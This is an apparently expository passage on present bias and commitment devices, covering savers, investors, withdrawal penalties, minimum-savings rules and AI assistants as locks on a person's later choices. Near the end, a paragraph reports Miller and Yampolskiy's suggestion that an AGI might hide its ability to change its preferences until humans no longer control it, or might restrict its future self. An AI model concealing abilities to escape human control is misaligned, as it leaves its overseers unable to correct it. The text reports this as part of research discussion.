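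The next table applies the standards to the three-period saver. Each figure is the share of its wealth that a self would give up to have the plan instead of the equilibrium. A minus sign means the self would have to be compensated to accept the plan.

| Plan | Self 0 | Self 1 | Self 2 | Long-run preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-committed (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 2.9% | −5.8% | 33% | 3.9% |
| (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7% | 1.5% |
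| (0.475, 0.275, 0.25) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 33% | 5.3% |
| Equal thirds | −3.0% | 21% | 50% | 9.1% |

Self 0 likes the pre-committed plan best. By the long-run preferences, equal thirds is best and the pre-committed plan ranks third, because self 0 is as biased towards its own period as the other selves are towards theirs. All the selves prefer the two plans in the middle to the equilibrium, but this does not determine which of the two to choose.

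O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the long-run standard and consider unanimity too demanding, because it often fails to rank two plans when nearly every self greatly prefers one and a single self prefers the other. For example, self 0 would lose 3 per cent under equal thirds, which is enough to block the plan even though self 1 would gain 21 per cent and self 2 would gain 50. Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, similarly object that unanimity offers no guidance to investors with different attitudes to risk who must share one portfolio, when their interests conflict and they need a compromise.

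An obvious objection to the long-run standard is that no self who makes decisions has the long-run preferences. In their defence, all of a β-δ agent's selves before Tuesday agree on how to weigh Tuesday against Wednesday, and only the Tuesday self disagrees. George Akerlof went further and treated this disagreement as a kind of illusion that makes today's costs look larger than they are. Strotz took nearly the opposite view. He called the present-biased weights the true ones and thought that parents and social pressure teach people to discount at a constant rate. He suggested that people who think it foolish to discount the future at all for being remote must have had an especially strict upbringing.

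The long-run standard also depends on the β-δ form, because weights of 1/(1 + t) have no β to set to 1. With those weights, an imaginary earlier self would still care more about the first period than the second, and its preferred plan would depend on how much earlier it lived. Strotz would trust a person's judgement about how to divide spending over the rest of their life, provided the plan began a couple of years from now, and this rule of thumb works here too. For the mean-variance investor, however, an earlier self is no more neutral than a later one. The earlier the self, the more news is still to come, and the more it wants its successors to narrow the gap between good and bad outcomes.

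One could add up the gains and losses of the different selves. Balter and Schweizer do this for different people. They convert each person's prospects into the sure sum the person would accept instead, then combine the sums in a way that reflects how much the planner dislikes inequality. The percentages in the table are also a kind of common unit. But somebody has to decide how much each self counts, and in Strotz's view this is just as hard as comparing the welfare of different people.

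He and Zhou conclude that it is hard, and perhaps not meaningful, to say which type of agent is superior, because no common criterion exists. This is right in general, since the standards rank the plans in the table differently, and foresight helps in some problems and hurts in others. But the standards can agree on particular problems. By all three, the pre-committed plan is better than the equilibrium for the saver with five periods, and the naive viewer's outcome is better than the sophisticated viewer's in the problem with four films.

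An agent with a lock can also choose a compromise between the pre-committed plan and the equilibrium. The three-period saver could lock in (0.475, 0.275, 0.25), which every self prefers to the equilibrium. This would cost self 0 about 0.2 per cent of its wealth compared with its favourite plan. Self 1 would still need the lock, because when its turn came it would give up about 4 per cent of the wealth it inherits to escape this compromise.

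## Commitment devices: how strong a lock must be and what it costs

So far, self 0 has been able to commit either perfectly or not at all. Real commitment devices usually let the agent break the commitment by accepting a penalty. A device that can't be broken can hold the agent to a plan that no longer makes sense.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard image of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Ulysses could also have plugged his own ears. A sophisticated agent without a commitment device would do that, like the potential addict who never tries the drug. The ropes let him hear the song and survive, but only because his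 crew cannot hear it and will ignore his later orders.

The song changes what Ulysses wants, so the story is not a pure case of present bias, but the remedy is the same. Strotz's examples of precommitment include joining the army, insurance policies and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that pay out in December). The low returns on both the policies and the clubs are otherwise hard to justify.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices more expensive, perhaps infinitely so, to help that person carry out their own plan. The definition depends on the motive. Someone who buys one chocolate bar instead of a box that is cheaper per bar may be guarding against temptation or may only want one bar, and the purchase looks the same either way.

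Bryan and colleagues call a commitment device hard if breaking the plan has a large economic cost, and soft if the consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit is hard, while an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft. Most devices fall in between. In the standard model, the label should have no effect because it changes neither the options nor their prices. Bryan and colleagues concede that economists have little satisfactory theory of soft devices, even though people seem to use them more often than hard ones.

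A commitment device can also serve present bias. Strotz counted buying on credit as precommitment, because the buyer enjoys something now and obliges later selves to pay for it. People also accept restraint more readily if it starts later. The US Army used to offer volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted. Strotz thought this appealed to men who wanted the army's security, but not right away.

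### Binding oneself and binding an opponent

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed a different use of commitment in 1956, at about the same time as Strotz. A negotiator who visibly gives up the power to make concessions can force the other side to make them. A general who burns the bridges behind his army shows the enemy that the army will not retreat. Bryan and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition. Their example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviet Union builds to deter attacks, with no wish to destroy the world.

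A commitment against an opponent works by changing what the opponent expects, so the opponent has to know about it. The doomsday device in the film fails because its builders kept it secret. A lock on one's own savings can work even if nobody else knows about it, because it changes what the later self can do. If deterrence fails, the agent has to carry out a threat it may never have wanted to carry out, whereas if a savings lock fails, the later self spends the money and may also pay a penalty.

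A locked account protects money from its owner and also from a spouse or neighbours who might ask for it. Bryan and colleagues report strong evidence from developing countries that people want commitment to guard against such requests. Demand for locked accounts therefore does not by itself show that customers have time-inconsistent preferences.

### The price of a lock

The three-period saver with β = 1/2 would pay up to 2.9 per cent of its initial wealth for a lock that makes self 1 divide its inheritance of 1/2 equally between periods 1 and 2. The cost could instead be a lower return. If the only locked account lost part of each deposit, self 0 would still use it for the 1/4 meant for period 2 as long as the loss was less than one ninth, or 11 per cent. A present-biased saver may therefore have good reason to join a Christmas club that pays no interest.

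Self 1 would pay up to 5.5 per cent of its inheritance to escape the plan, so if it can cancel for a flat fee of 5 per cent, it will do so and then overspend. All three selves are then worse off than without a lock, because the fee reduces the later selves' consumption and brings no benefit in return.

A sophisticated self 0 would foresee this and set an easier plan. A fee of 1 per cent of the inheritance is enough to make self 1 accept a split of about 60 to 40 instead of the 67 to 33 it would choose freely. This lock is worth 1.9 per cent of wealth to self 0, about two thirds as much as a perfect lock. A small fee achieves this much because a small move away from self 1's preferred split costs self 1 very little and benefits self 0 a lot.

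Many accounts charge in proportion to the amount withdrawn, which is a much weaker deterrent than a flat fee. Under an equal split, self 1 values a little more consumption now twice as much as a little more in period 2, so the charge must take at least half of each withdrawal to stop the first one. In general, it must take at least 1 − β of each withdrawal. Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents*, report that American retirement accounts charge a 10 per cent tax penalty on withdrawals before age 59½. That rate is too low to hold this saver to an equal split, but the 55 per cent that Britain used to tax people who took more than a quarter of their pension savings would be enough.

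| Lock on self 1 | Best division of 1/2 it can enforce | Value to self 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 and 0.17 | 0 |
| Charge of 10% on early withdrawals | 0.32 and 0.18 | 0.8% |
| Flat fee of 1% of the inheritance | 0.30 and 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Flat fee of 5.5%, or charge of 50% on withdrawals | 0.25 and 0.25 | 2.9% |

To get the 0.8 per cent in the second row, self 0 must lock up no more than 0.179, the largest deposit that the charge will stop self 1 from drawing on. Self 1 then withdraws nothing and pays no charge. If a naive self 0 put the full 0.25 into the same account, self 1 would withdraw 0.074 and lose a tenth of that in charges. The account would then improve the outcome by less than 0.1 per cent of wealth, judged by self 0's preferences.

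Liu and colleagues study partly naive savers, who know they will be biased but underestimate by how much. In their model, a stiffer withdrawal penalty makes a fully sophisticated saver happier, but not necessarily a partly naive one. When the penalty is low, the partly naive saver may even be happier than the sophisticated one.

### Which options to remove

An agent facing a task with many steps may not need to lock every later choice. The viewer with one coupon and four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, went to the worst film because it foresaw that it would give in during week 3. If the cinema is closed that week, the week-2 self waits, because it values the last film at 6.5 and the current one at 5. The week-1 self then waits too. Locking week 3 alone therefore gets the viewer to the film worth 13, even though without the lock it would have used its coupon before week 3.

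Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, use graphs to study this kind of problem in general. Each node of the graph is a stage of the task and each edge is an action with a cost. The agent travels from a start node s to a goal t and can never return to a node. At each node, it multiplies the cost of its next step by b = 1/β and counts all later costs in full, as in Rasmusen's version of present bias. A sophisticated agent works backwards from t. If C(v) is the true cost of the route that its later selves will take from v, the agent at u moves to the node v that minimises

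b × cost(u, v) + C(v).

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times that of the lowest-cost route. The proof also works backwards. At u, the agent could take the first step of the lowest-cost route. It would estimate the cost of doing so as b times the cost of that step, plus the cost its later selves would incur from there, which is at most b times the cost of the rest of the route. The agent rejects this step only for an option it considers no worse. A naive agent's cost, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

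An agent that underestimates its bias only slightly can do as badly as a naive one. If it overestimates its bias, believing the factor is b′ when it is a smaller b, its cost is at most b′ times the minimum. An agent unsure of its bias therefore has some reason to assume the worst, at least when it is trying to keep costs down.

When the edges carry rewards instead of costs, the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, and the sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share, as in a longer version of the film example. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three ways for a sophisticated agent to change the graph in advance:

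- It can pay at the start to increase some later rewards. This solves the film problem, where a slightly better last film would be enough, but in other graphs the agent still gets an exponentially small share.
- It can add shortcuts that carry no reward but skip the nodes where it would give in. With n nodes, it can then always get at least 1/(bn) of the best total.
- It can delete edges. For any k above 2, provided that n is greater than b, deleting at most 2/k of the edges guarantees at least n^(−k) of the best total.

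The last guarantee is much better than an exponential loss but still weak. With 1,000 nodes and k = 10, the agent deletes up to a fifth of its options and is guaranteed only 10⁻³⁰ of the best total. For b = 2, the shortcuts guarantee 1/2,000 of it. These are worst cases, and in the film problem one deletion recovers the best total.

A larger prize is not always a substitute for a lock. Suppose b = 2, and a job has a first stage that costs 3 and a second stage that costs 3 if done promptly or 5 if delayed. With a prize of 9, the agent knows it would not finish after a delay, because the 5 would then feel like 10. It therefore expects to be prompt, counts the total cost as 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and starts. With a prize of 10, it would finish even after a delay, so the later self would delay, because 3 now feels like 6 and 5 later feels like only 5. The first self therefore counts the total cost as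 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and does not start. If the option to delay were removed, the agent would start for any prize of 9 or more.

If the aim is to get a sophisticated agent to the goal for the smallest possible prize, the best graph is a single path with every alternative removed. A computer can find this path quickly.

For a naive agent, penalties are sometimes better than removing every other option. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) shows that the prize the agent needs can be smaller with penalties than with deletions by a factor of up to 1/β. In the most extreme example, the agent faces a long series of easy steps, with a harder shortcut available at each one. It always plans to take the shortcut after one more easy step, and a tiny fee on the shortcut makes that plan look better than taking the shortcut now, so the agent keeps going until it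 reaches the goal. If the shortcuts were deleted, it would have to consider all the remaining steps and would need a bigger prize. The penalties can be set so that the agent never pays one. But the example works only because the agent is wrong about what it will do next, so a sophisticated agent could not use the method on itself.

### When a fixed plan is worse than none

A single path can be the best design in these graphs because nothing unexpected happens in them. Bryan and colleagues give an example without this certainty, in which a runner about to start a ten-mile training session signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If running turns out to feel worse than losing $1,000, she walks and pays. A large enough penalty would keep her running, but that may not be good for her either. Halfway through, she probably knows more about how much running hurts than she did at home,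 where she may have been relying on a faded memory of the pain.

To see what this costs, suppose the saver reaches period 1 with wealth 1 and then learns how much it needs to spend. Self 0 ranks the outcomes by

θ ln c₁ + ln c₂,

and self 1 ranks them by θ ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂. Both selves agree that a higher θ, for example because of an illness, is a reason to spend more in period 1. Self 1 also has its usual bias. Self 0 would like self 1 to consume the fraction θ/(θ + 1) of the wealth, but self 1 prefers θ/(θ + ½).

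Suppose θ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If self 0 must fix one plan in advance, it chooses equal halves. If self 1 is free to choose, it consumes 0.5 when θ is low and 0.75 when θ is high, whereas self 0 would prefer 0.33 and 0.6. The table gives self 0's average utility under these rules and two others explained below. The second column of results is for a saver whose needs vary more, with θ equal to 0.2 or 1.8.

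| Rule for period 1 | θ is 0.5 or 1.5 | θ is 0.2 or 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Free choice | −1.429 | −1.277 |
| Best minimum-savings rule | −1.361 | −1.206 |
| Choice between two set plans | −1.323 | −1.183 |
| Plan that adapts to the true θ | −1.319 | −1.183 |

In the first case, self 0 would pay 2.1 per cent of its wealth to replace free choice with the fixed plan. In the second, it would pay 5.3 per cent to get rid of the fixed plan, even though self 1 is as biased as before. A rigid lock is therefore worth having only if the bias is large compared with the variation in the agent's needs.

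### Why self 1 may not tell the truth

The adaptive plan is best in both cases, but only self 1 observes θ. If self 0 lets self 1 report θ and applies the matching plan, self 1 may lie. When θ is either 0.5 or 1.5, the plan for low θ lets self 1 consume 0.33, and the plan for high θ lets it consume 0.6. A self 1 with θ = 0.5 would most like to consume 0.5, but it prefers 0.6 to 0.33, so it reports θ = 1.5.

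When θ is either 0.2 or 1.8, self 1 reports it truthfully. With θ = 0.2, it needs so little in period 1 that, even with its bias, it prefers consuming 0.17 under the plan for low θ to consuming 0.64 under the plan for high θ. Self 0 can therefore offer both plans, let self 1 choose, and lose nothing by not knowing θ. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) prove that when θ has two possible values, self 1 is honest as long as β is above some critical level. The saver's β of 0.5 is above the critical level in this case, 0.32, but below the level in the other case, 0.58.

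When self 1 would lie about θ, self 0 can change the two plans until self 1 no longer wants to. Under the best pair, self 1 can consume either 0.375 or 0.625, but nothing in between. If θ is low, self 1 is just willing to take the smaller amount, because the larger one would leave too little for period 2. Both amounts are higher than self 0 would like, but on average self 0 does almost as well as if it could observe θ.

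### Minimum-savings rules

Amador and colleagues ask which options self 0 should leave open when θ can take any value in a range. They prove that the best set always includes a minimum-savings rule, which requires self 1 to save at least a certain amount.

With β = 1/2, self 1 makes the choice that self 0 would make if θ were twice as high. If θ can never exceed 1.8, any self 1 with θ above 0.9 wants to consume more than self 0 would want at any possible θ. Letting these selves choose different amounts would only let those with higher θ consume still more, so it is better to hold them all to the same limit. Amador and colleagues show that the limit should also apply to some selves with θ a little below 0.9.

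If θ is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.8, the best rule is to save at least 45 per cent. The quarter of selves with θ below 0.6 would save more than this anyway, so the rule binds only the others. For self 0, the rule is worth 1.2 per cent of wealth more than a fixed plan and 3.7 per cent more than free choice. If θ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best rule binds every self, so it is the same as the fixed plan.

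A minimum-savings rule is sometimes all that self 0 needs. Amador and colleagues prove that this is so exactly when

F(θ) + (1 − β) θ f(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the rule starts to bind. Here f is the probability density of θ, and F(θ) is the probability that θ is no higher than the given value. In effect, high values of θ must not become rare too quickly. With β = 1/2, the density may fall by at most 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in θ.

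This matters because self 0 could ban a small range of amounts in the middle. Selves who would have chosen from that range would then have to move down, which self 0 likes, or up, which it dislikes. The ban helps if many more of these selves are at the lower end of the range than at the upper end. With only two possible values of θ, all the selves are at two points, so the two set plans beat the minimum-savings rule. The condition holds for many common distributions, and for almost any distribution if the bias is small. The required saving rises as the bias gets stronger.

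Self 0 can impose such a rule on itself, without a contract that mentions θ, by putting the minimum amount in an account it cannot touch until period 2 and leaving the rest accessible. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* had already studied savers who bind themselves with illiquid assets, and the result here means such an asset can be the best commitment device available, even for an agent who values flexibility.

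In the three-period model of *How risk aversion shapes the trade-off between commitment and flexibility* (2024), a more risk-averse agent buys more illiquid assets. The agent does this to protect its last self from income shocks, but this leaves the middle self less free to respond once it knows how large the shock is.

### Penalties and escape clauses

A minimum-savings rule allows no exceptions, while most real accounts allow early withdrawal for a charge. Self 0 sees the charge as wasted money, but the charge can separate selves who need the money from those who are only tempted, because a self with a low θ is less willing to pay. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, show that the best contract in the model of Amador and colleagues can include such penalties. They also point out that people make many early withdrawals despite the charges, mostly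 because they suddenly need cash. Paying the charge therefore does not always mean that the device was too weak.

If a third party can check θ, a strict limit can allow exceptions. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an agent who knows more than its principal but always wants to go further than the principal would. If the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent may do anything up to the limit. If the limit is too tight for the circumstances, it can request an audit and then take whatever action the facts justify.

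How much to spend on checking depends on how well self 0 can do without it. For the saver whose θ is 0.5 or 1.5, replacing the two set plans with a plan based on the true θ is worth only 0.2 per cent of wealth. When θ is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.8, a human or machine observer who always knew θ would be worth 1.8 per cent on top of the minimum-savings rule.

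## The argument that a machine can serve as a commitment device

Ulysses needed a crew that would follow his earlier orders and ignore his later ones. A computer program can store a plan for years and carry it out, and it has no present bias unless somebody builds one in. These properties are the basis for the claim that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, as long as the person it serves cannot switch it off.

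Balter and Schweizer similarly argue that a planner who acts for other people can plausibly commit to a strategy, for instance by signing a contract with the clients at the outset. In one version, the planner judges a shared portfolio by averaging the sure sums that the clients would accept instead. Suppose two clients are equally rich, and stocks have the same risk and return as in the mean-variance example. Investing alone, the bold client would keep 100 per cent of their wealth in stock and the cautious client 20 per cent. With thirty years to go, the planner puts 95 per cent in stock, because over that long the bold client's sure sum grows large enough to dominate the average. With ten years to go, the planner would want only 36 per cent in stock.

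After twenty years, the planner wants to abandon its strategy, but the contract prevents this because the bold client has no reason to agree to a change. Both clients have time-consistent preferences, so only the planner needs binding. A contract between a present-biased saver and the provider of a machine is different because the two parties can cancel it whenever they both like, and one of them is the later self whom the contract was supposed to bind. Although the contract commits the machine to the saver, it therefore does not commit the saver to the plan.

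For a machine to hold its principal to the pre-committed strategy, four things must be true:

- The principal can specify the plan for the circumstances that will arise.
- Only the later selves' choices stand in the plan's way.
- The machine carries out the stored plan.
- The principal cannot override, replace or work around the machine.

### Writing the plan down

The plans of the three-period saver and the mean-variance investor can each be written in a line of code. The saver's machine must divide the remaining wealth equally between the last two periods. The investor's machine must hold stock worth twice the gap between current wealth and 149.5. A program will follow either rule in situations where a person would hesitate. For example, if the investor's wealth has fallen from 100 to 80 after five years, the program must borrow 59 and hold 139 in stock. A locked account could not do this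 because it can only block withdrawals.

Everyday plans are harder to specify. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that omits the checked bags without saying so. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. According to Wagman, the permissions people give agents still mostly cover price limits, timing and product details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds cryptographic signatures that record what a user asked for and approved, but a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the request.

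Wagman's remedy is a fuller mandate that states the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and when the agent must come back and ask. This is sensible for a holiday, but asking is a weakness in a commitment device because the agent would be asking the later self whom the plan was meant to bind. That self would make more of the decisions if the user had foreseen fewer cases.

Miller and Yampolskiy find the same limit when a machine tries to bind its future self. If the future self will face too many kinds of situation, the present self cannot specify in advance what to do in each.

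### What a machine adds to a plain lock

A machine can also observe the principal's circumstances and adapt the plan to them, which would reduce the need to ask. When the saver's needs were spread evenly over a range, an observer who always knew them was worth 1.8 per cent of wealth more than the best minimum-savings rule. Real machines will make mistakes, but the accuracy they need can be calculated.

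The saver reaches period 1 with wealth 1 and has either low needs (θ = 0.5) or high needs (θ = 1.5), with equal probability. A machine reads bank records and medical bills and classifies the needs as high or low. Self 0 sets a spending limit for each classification, allowing for the chance of error, and self 1 has no say.

| Accuracy of the machine | Self 0's average utility |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | −1.386 |
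| 81% | −1.361 |
| 90% | −1.344 |
| 98.5% | −1.323 |
| 100% | −1.319 |

A machine that is right 81 per cent of the time is about as good as the best minimum-savings rule. But it must be right more than 98 per cent of the time to beat the simpler arrangement in which self 1, who knows its own needs, chooses between two fixed plans. A good design might use the machine's reading to decide which pair of plans to offer self 1.

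The calculation assumes that self 1 cannot influence the machine's verdict, but in practice the principal supplies much of the evidence. Someone who wants the machine to release money for medical costs can book expensive treatment, and someone who chats with an assistant every day can complain to it. So a machine is most useful when it can rely on evidence that the principal would find hard to produce on purpose, such as a redundancy notice from an employer.

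### Obstacles other than the later selves

A machine can also help people whose later selves agree with the plan. Many people forget to move money into savings, or find it tedious, and would be glad at every date to have a program do it for them. The program saves them trouble but does not bind them. A rise in savings after people automate their transfers therefore does not by itself show that the machine worked as a commitment device.

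Commitment also doesn't help when the plan rests on a mistake. If an investor plans for a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 when the true figure is 0.2, the pre-committed strategy is worth 29.4, compared with 100 for cash. A machine would carry out that strategy to the last trade, whereas a human investor might stop out of fear after the first heavy losses and be better off as a result.

Other people can also stop a machine from carrying out a plan. The investor with a wealth of 80 needs a lender willing to advance another 59. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can now shop for their users through a digital wallet, but *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026), merchants that accept agents must still make sure that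 their websites do not block them by accident and that their fraud checks recognise agents' purchases as legitimate.

### Storing the plan or solving the problem again

The most natural way to program an assistant is to give it the principal's preferences and have it look for the best plan whenever it has to act. If the preferences are time-inconsistent, this produces the naive strategy, because the machine makes a new plan at every date.

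The three-period saver then ends up with (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), the same path as without a machine.

The mean-variance investor can end up worse off than if they had not invested. The table below shows what happens in the ten-year example if the machine follows the pre-committed plan but replaces it with a new one at fixed intervals. The mean of final wealth is 139.5 in every row.

| When the machine makes a new plan | Standard deviation of final wealth | Value to self 0 |
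|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.9 | 119.8 |
| Once, after five years | 27.0 | 103.1 |
| Every year | 32.9 | 85.4 |
| Every month | 34.2 | 81.1 |
| Continuously | 34.3 | 80.7 |

Revising the plan once lowers the value below the equilibrium strategy's 108.0, and revising it every year lowers the value below that of cash. A machine that updates its plan more often does more harm.

Existing automated investment managers, or robo-advisers, are closer to this design than to a commitment device. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) reports that most of them use mean-variance analysis, assume that the client's risk aversion will stay constant, and re-optimise the portfolio whenever the client's risk profile changes.

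To act as a commitment device, a machine must therefore store something from date 0. If it stores only a list of actions, it cannot respond to news. If the payer in the Monday example is about to go bankrupt, a machine with the instruction "wait until Wednesday" will collect nothing.

It is better to store the objective, with its weights attached to calendar dates. Miller and Yampolskiy give a formula for this. If the original weight on a reward t days away is 1/(1 + t), then m days later the machine should use

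1/(1 + t + m).

On Tuesday, m is 1, so the machine still uses Monday's weights and waits for the 30. If new information shows that the payer is going bankrupt, the machine can put a lower value on the 30 and take the 16. It can recalculate any number of times, because its weights no longer depend on when it does so. For the mean-variance investor, the induced objective serves the same purpose, and the machine only has to store the target of 149.5.

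Editing the stored information is also the easiest way to break the commitment. After wealth falls to 80, the year-5 self would want a target of 102.3. Changing one number in the machine's memory is enough to make it follow that self's new plan.

### Machines that look for an equilibrium

Some programs are designed to find the equilibrium strategy. Lesmana and Pun propose one that can learn by trial and error, and call the basic method backward policy iteration. It starts with any strategy that specifies an action for every date and state, and then improves it in sweeps:

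1. Begin at the last date on which the agent acts.
2. For each state at that date, calculate what every possible action is worth to the self who is then in charge, given that later selves will follow the strategy as it now stands.
3. If some action is better than the current one, adopt it. Otherwise, keep the current action.
4. Move back one date and repeat, until the sweep reaches date 0.
5. Start another sweep, and stop when a whole sweep changes nothing.

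The difficult step is valuing an action. An ordinary learning program adds today's reward to the value of the next state. With time-inconsistent preferences, that value reflects the preferences of the next self, which differ from those of the present self. The program therefore keeps separate records of the rewards, final payoff and final state that each strategy leads to, and uses them to convert the next self's value into the present self's. This conversion is the discrete-time version of the correction terms in the extended Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman system.

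Lesmana and Pun prove that the method must stop if there are finitely many states and actions. Nothing changes after the latest date at which a sweep alters the strategy, and at that date the change benefits the acting self in at least one state and hurts it in none. The program can therefore never return to a strategy it has discarded, and it will eventually run out of new ones. When it stops, no self wants to change its action in any state, so the strategy is an equilibrium. If the program always adopts the best action, and not just any better one, it finds an equilibrium in one sweep.

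Suppose this program starts from the three-period saver's pre-committed plan. The first sweep begins with self 1, which would rather consume two thirds of its inheritance than divide it equally as the plan requires. The program makes that change and moves back to self 0, which has no reason to alter its consumption of 1/2. The second sweep changes nothing, and the program returns (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). This is an improvement by the program's standard, although self 0 prefers the original plan.

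The automated adviser that Capponi and colleagues design also computes an equilibrium strategy. It treats the client at each future date as a separate player and works backwards from the last date. It accounts for changes in the client's risk aversion, which can depend on age, personal events and the state of the economy. For example, clients tend to become less risk-averse after the market rises. A gain today then leads to a larger stock holding tomorrow, which magnifies the effect of today's return on final wealth. The adviser therefore generally holds less stock than it would for a client whose risk aversion didn't respond to the market.

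This adviser distinguishes the client's actual risk aversion from the figure the client reports, which is too high after bad returns and too low after good ones, so it does not simply follow the client's latest wishes. Asking the client more often keeps the adviser up to date but makes it more vulnerable to these swings in mood. Capponi and colleagues show that the best interval between questions is longer for clients with stronger biases and shorter for those whose circumstances change quickly.

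A machine that seeks equilibrium strategies can do the calculations for a sophisticated agent that has no commitment device, and it doesn't need to stop the agent from changing its instructions later. Someone who wants to be held to an earlier plan needs a machine that does prevent such changes.

### Machines whose own preferences are time-inconsistent

The machines discussed so far have a fixed objective or take one from their principal. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities, whose own preferences are time-inconsistent. They think such inconsistency is quite likely. If the AGI's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting make them so. If its designers copy human preferences, they may copy the inconsistency too.

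Such a machine has the same problem as its principal, but it may be able to solve it by rewriting its own preferences with the formula above. The result depends on when it does so. If the machine in the Monday example rewrites its preferences on Monday, it will wait for the 30. If it cannot do so until Tuesday, it will lock in its Tuesday preferences and take the 16. Making itself consistent therefore does not ensure that the machine will follow the plan its principal had at date 0.

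Miller and Yampolskiy also list reasons why a machine might not change its preferences. Its creators may have prevented it from doing so, or it may dislike the change itself. It may be too busy pursuing other goals, or may want to hide the ability until humans no longer control it. Or it may prefer to bind its future self by other means, such as reducing that self's intelligence and restricting its information. The future self would know what the earlier one wanted and that the earlier one was better at making decisions, so it might choose to obey. They note that this is dangerous, since a less intelligent machine may make bad decisions.

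Their last reason is that the formula needs a reliable measure of elapsed time. Their example is relativity, under which a copy of the machine that travelled at high speed would return with different preferences from the one that stayed behind. A home computer has a simpler version of this problem if its user can reset the clock.

Miller and Yampolskiy advise designers to give machines time-consistent preferences where they can. This advice is clearly right for a commitment device, because a machine that may abandon the stored plan is no better than a later self that may do so. But a consistent machine may still have the wrong objective, so its designers will want to be able to switch it off. The principal can then use the same off-switch to escape the commitment, even when the machine is working perfectly.

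### Switching the machine off

If a commitment exists only in a machine's software, the user can shut the machine down. The original claim allows for this by applying only if the user cannot switch the machine off, but that condition assumes away most of the difficulty. A saver who could be sure of never interfering with the machine in period 1 would already have much of the self-control it is meant to supply.

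If overriding the machine takes no money or effort, self 1 has the same options with the machine as without it. In the standard model, it will therefore divide its wealth the same way, and the stored plan takes effect only if it does nothing. An override that takes some effort works like a flat fee. For the three-period saver, a fee of 1 per cent of the inheritance secured about two thirds of the benefit of a perfect lock. Spending two minutes in an app would be a far smaller burden than that fee for somebody with large savings, but it may deter a small purchase, such as a late-night snack.

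### Getting round the machine

The principal can also leave the machine running and undo its effect elsewhere. Suppose the machine gives the saver 1/4 to consume in period 1 and locks the other 1/4 away until period 2. Self 1's bias will lead it to borrow against the locked money at any interest rate below 100 per cent for the period.

At an interest rate of 20 per cent, self 1 borrows about 0.056, consumes 0.306 and leaves 0.183 for period 2 after repaying the loan. By self 0's preferences, the lock is then worth only 0.2 per cent of wealth, compared with 2.9 per cent if nobody will lend.

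An investor can escape in a similar way. At year 5, with a wealth of 80, the machine holds 139.1 in stock, but the investor's year-5 self wants only 44.5. The investor can open an account with another broker and sell borrowed stock worth 94.6. The two accounts together then hold the desired 44.5, while the machine keeps following the stored plan. Similarly, someone who objects to one company's assistant can use another company's.

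A machine with access to all of the principal's accounts could detect such moves and respond to them. If the investor sold 94.6 of stock elsewhere, the machine could buy another 94.6. This could lead to an expensive series of offsetting trades, which the principal can usually end by withdrawing the machine's access. A reliable commitment therefore has to involve the banks, brokers and lenders that the later self might deal with.

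### Delaying the exit

A machine could also let its principal override the plan, but only after a waiting period. Under β-δ preferences, an instruction that takes effect one period after the principal gives it can affect only future periods, so β cancels and the self who gives the instruction weighs those periods just as self 0 did. The saver with five periods could change the plan at any time on one period's notice, but without new information would never want to. The delay therefore holds the saver to the plan as firmly as a perfect lock would, while letting the saver respond to any news that arrives a period ahead. Its main drawback is that the saver cannot reach the money in a sudden emergency.

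Under hyperbolic discounting, a delay reduces the conflict but does not remove it. With weights of 1/(1 + t), a day's notice is enough to make the agent in the Monday example wait for the 30, because it must decide on Monday. But a self that decides one day ahead will still give up more to get a reward a day sooner than a self that decides ten days ahead.

A delay does very little to hold the mean-variance investor to the original plan. The year-5 self rejects that plan because of the losses it has suffered, and will still reject it a month later. If changing the plan requires a month's notice, the year-5 self has to follow the old plan for one more month and can then follow its own for the remaining four years and eleven months.

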